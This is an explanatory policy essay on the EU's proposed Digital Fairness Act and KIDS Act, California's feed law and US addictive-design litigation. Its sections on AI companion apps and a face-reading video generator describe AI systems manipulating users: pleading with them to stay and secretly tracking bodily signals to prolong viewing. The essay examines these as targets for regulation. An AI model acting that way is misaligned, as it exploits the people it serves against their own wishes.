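On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to businesses of any size that deal with consumers. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal. If they adopt it, the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

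Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions among them. Companies would mainly have to let people turn such features off.

AI companions that simulate a friend or partner are an obvious candidate for the rule on AI interactions, but it is hard to say what the switch should turn off. An app can drop its streaks and keep its other features, but a companion's displays of affection may be the whole product. Replika's users were distressed when the company removed only one part of the relationship.

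Other parts of the proposal might do more about companion apps that pressure people to stay. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", which consumer law protects. A regulator could then challenge an app's manipulative reply to a goodbye even if the user bought nothing. The proposal would also ban ten deceptive design practices outright, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. This ban might cover a companion app that answers every goodbye with another plea to stay, if a court accepts that a chatbot's sentences are part of its interface.

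The DFA also has rules on spending in games. Many games sell loot boxes, whose random prizes resemble a slot machine's unpredictable payouts. Players often pay for them in a virtual currency, which makes the cost harder to track. Article 14 would require sellers to show the real-money value of anything priced in a paid-for virtual currency. In games that are directed at minors, or that a company knows minors play, the currency would be off by default for minors until a parent approved it. Showing real-money prices would make losses easier to see, but the prizes would be just as unpredictable.

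The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. In cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Breaking any of the new digital-fairness duties would automatically count as unfair, so regulators would not have to show that a missing off switch had changed anyone's decision.

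### An off switch or an off default

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that the DFA leaves too much work to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea, partly for fear of disrupting business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt into such features. Respondents to a consultation are not a representative sample, but the result makes it harder to argue that consumers want these features on by default.

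Domínguez de Olazábal compares the proposal to cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate. The experiment by Farronato and colleagues showed how much one extra click matters, so a switch three menus deep would probably have little effect. According to Tech Policy Press, the DFA would require accessible and effective controls, so a company that buried them could be breaking the law, but regulators would again have to argue about each design.

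The Commission has also told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, but its proposed DFA would only require businesses in general to offer a switch for turning them off. There is a reasonable case for treating Meta more strictly, because it runs two enormous platforms and is accused of failing to control a specific risk. The DFA would also cover services like a small audiobook app whose listeners want the next chapter to start automatically. A compromise might be to require large short-video feeds to turn these features off by default and other services to offer a switch.

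Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies could use the switch as a defence. The DFA separately bans manipulative interfaces, and some addictive features might break that ban even if users can turn them off. The proposal doesn't make clear how the two rules interact.

### The KIDS Act proposal

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would bar children under 13 from creating social media accounts and set tiered restrictions on access for those under 15, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Like the DFA, it is not yet law. These two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, as Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*.

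Article 17 of the DFA identifies features by whether they tend to encourage compulsive or excessive use, while one part of the KIDS Act restricts the signals used to choose what a feed shows. Martin reports that under this part, platforms could not rely solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

The word "solely" could weaken the rule. A platform that gave stated preferences 1% of the weight in the ranking formula above, and engagement 99%, would no longer rely solely on engagement. A court might reject such an obvious workaround, but a rule requiring a substantial weight for children's stated preferences would be harder to evade.

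The rules would also overlap. The DSA already requires platforms to protect minors, and Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the DFA addresses many of the same design practices as the KIDS Act.

### Would the rules cover bodily signals?

The DSA's strictest duties might not apply to a start-up running the video app described earlier, which secretly reads faces and generates clips to keep people watching. Those duties cover only very large platforms and search engines, and the start-up might be too small. It could also argue that it isn't a platform, because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores and publicly shares material for its users, and the start-up would generate every clip itself. Meta and TikTok would have more trouble making that argument if they added such clips to their existing feeds.

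The DFA would apply to the start-up, which would probably have to let people turn off autoplay and endless scrolling. But the app could still read their faces while they tapped for each new clip. The Commission could deal with this later, because the proposal would let it update the rules in Article 17 without a new law.

Rules about viewing time and engagement have a similar gap, because a company could replace viewing time with pupil width or with a model's prediction of how viewers' brains will respond. "Engagement" usually means recorded use, such as clicks and return visits, so a pulse reading might not count as an engagement signal under the KIDS Act, depending on the final definition.

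EDRi made a demand that would have covered the face-reading app more directly. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), it asked lawmakers to presume that addictive design is unfair if it removes cues to stop or uses "emotional profiling". Article 12 of the DFA would ban adverts targeted with sensitive personal data, such as health data, which could include heart-rate records. The ban would not apply to the videos between adverts.

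### The Los Angeles verdict

Americans have sued social media companies under ordinary negligence law. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M. The plaintiff had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed the apps for depression, suicidal thoughts and a distorted body image. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial.

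US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff's lawyers therefore focused on design features, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and cosmetic filters. The judge told jurors not to base their decision on the content of posts and videos. The lawyers also presented emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed raising the time people spent on the company's app by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta had since changed its approach.

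Meta blamed the plaintiff's problems on a difficult family life. YouTube said it was more like television than social media.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was $1.8 million. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta's 2025 revenue averaged about $4.2 million every 11 minutes. But the trial was a test case for well over a thousand similar claims, and a thousand awards of the same size would total $6 billion.

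The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, not whether it was the only cause. They were judging one person's history, and nobody can know how that childhood would have gone without Instagram. The verdict therefore adds little to the scientific evidence on social media and mental health. It matters legally because it shows that a claim about design can persuade a jury.

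TikTok has also settled a case in Alabama. Martin reports that EU officials told journalists the settlement addresses the recommendation system in less depth than their own November case.

### California's feed law and free speech

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that uses information about the viewer or the viewer's device to select or rank media that users generate or share. Minors can still search for videos or follow particular creators. The state doesn't have to prove that a feed excites anyone or causes harm. But because the definition covers only media from users, a company could argue that clips from its own generator fall outside it.

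California has since added heavier penalties. Rijo (2026), in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*, reports that platforms now face civil penalties of up to that amount per child for showing autoplay or algorithmic feeds to children under 16, and that only the state can enforce them. A platform with 100,000 such users in California could in theory be fined up to $5 billion.

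NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the 2024 law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It argued that choosing which posts to show is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and that minors have a right to receive lawful speech. California replied that the law regulates how platforms deliver videos, not what the videos express.

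In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the feed restrictions as a whole. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, and that a trade association could not establish this for all its members at once. The court did block a rule on hiding like counts. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated feeds that apply a company's own content standards as protected expression, but left open the central issue of whether feeds that respond only to how users behave are also protected. A generator guided by skin conductance would be an extreme case of the second kind. Its owner would struggle to say what message it was expressing, since it might never have looked at the clips. Still, people may have a right to watch a generated film, as with any other film, regardless of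 why it was made.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

ITIF (2026), a US think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category" and says that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the features cause addiction. It argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally apply to books and television. The objection has some force because the World Health Organization recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but not social media addiction.

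American courts have rejected laws on similar grounds. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The studies behind the ban showed correlations between violent games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused the aggression.

A law could avoid covering books and television by defining use as excessive when people use a product more than they want to, a gap that Allcott and colleagues measured. A novel that someone gladly finishes at 3 a.m. would not count as excessive use, and neither would most television.

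In the Commission's consultation, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing EU law already covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Existing law prohibits many deceptive designs, but the Digital Services Act's ban applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer and data-protection law already cover. The Digital Fairness Act would extend a similar ban to every trader with an online interface.

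The more a rule takes away from people, the more evidence lawmakers should have for it. An off switch removes nothing from people who like autoplay, so modest evidence should be enough to justify one. If features are off by default, users who like them need a few taps to turn them back on. Barring children from a service is a much greater restriction, and lawmakers should have direct evidence that it improves children's sleep or mental health. The age limits now taking effect in several countries may provide some, if researchers compare children just above and below the cut-off.
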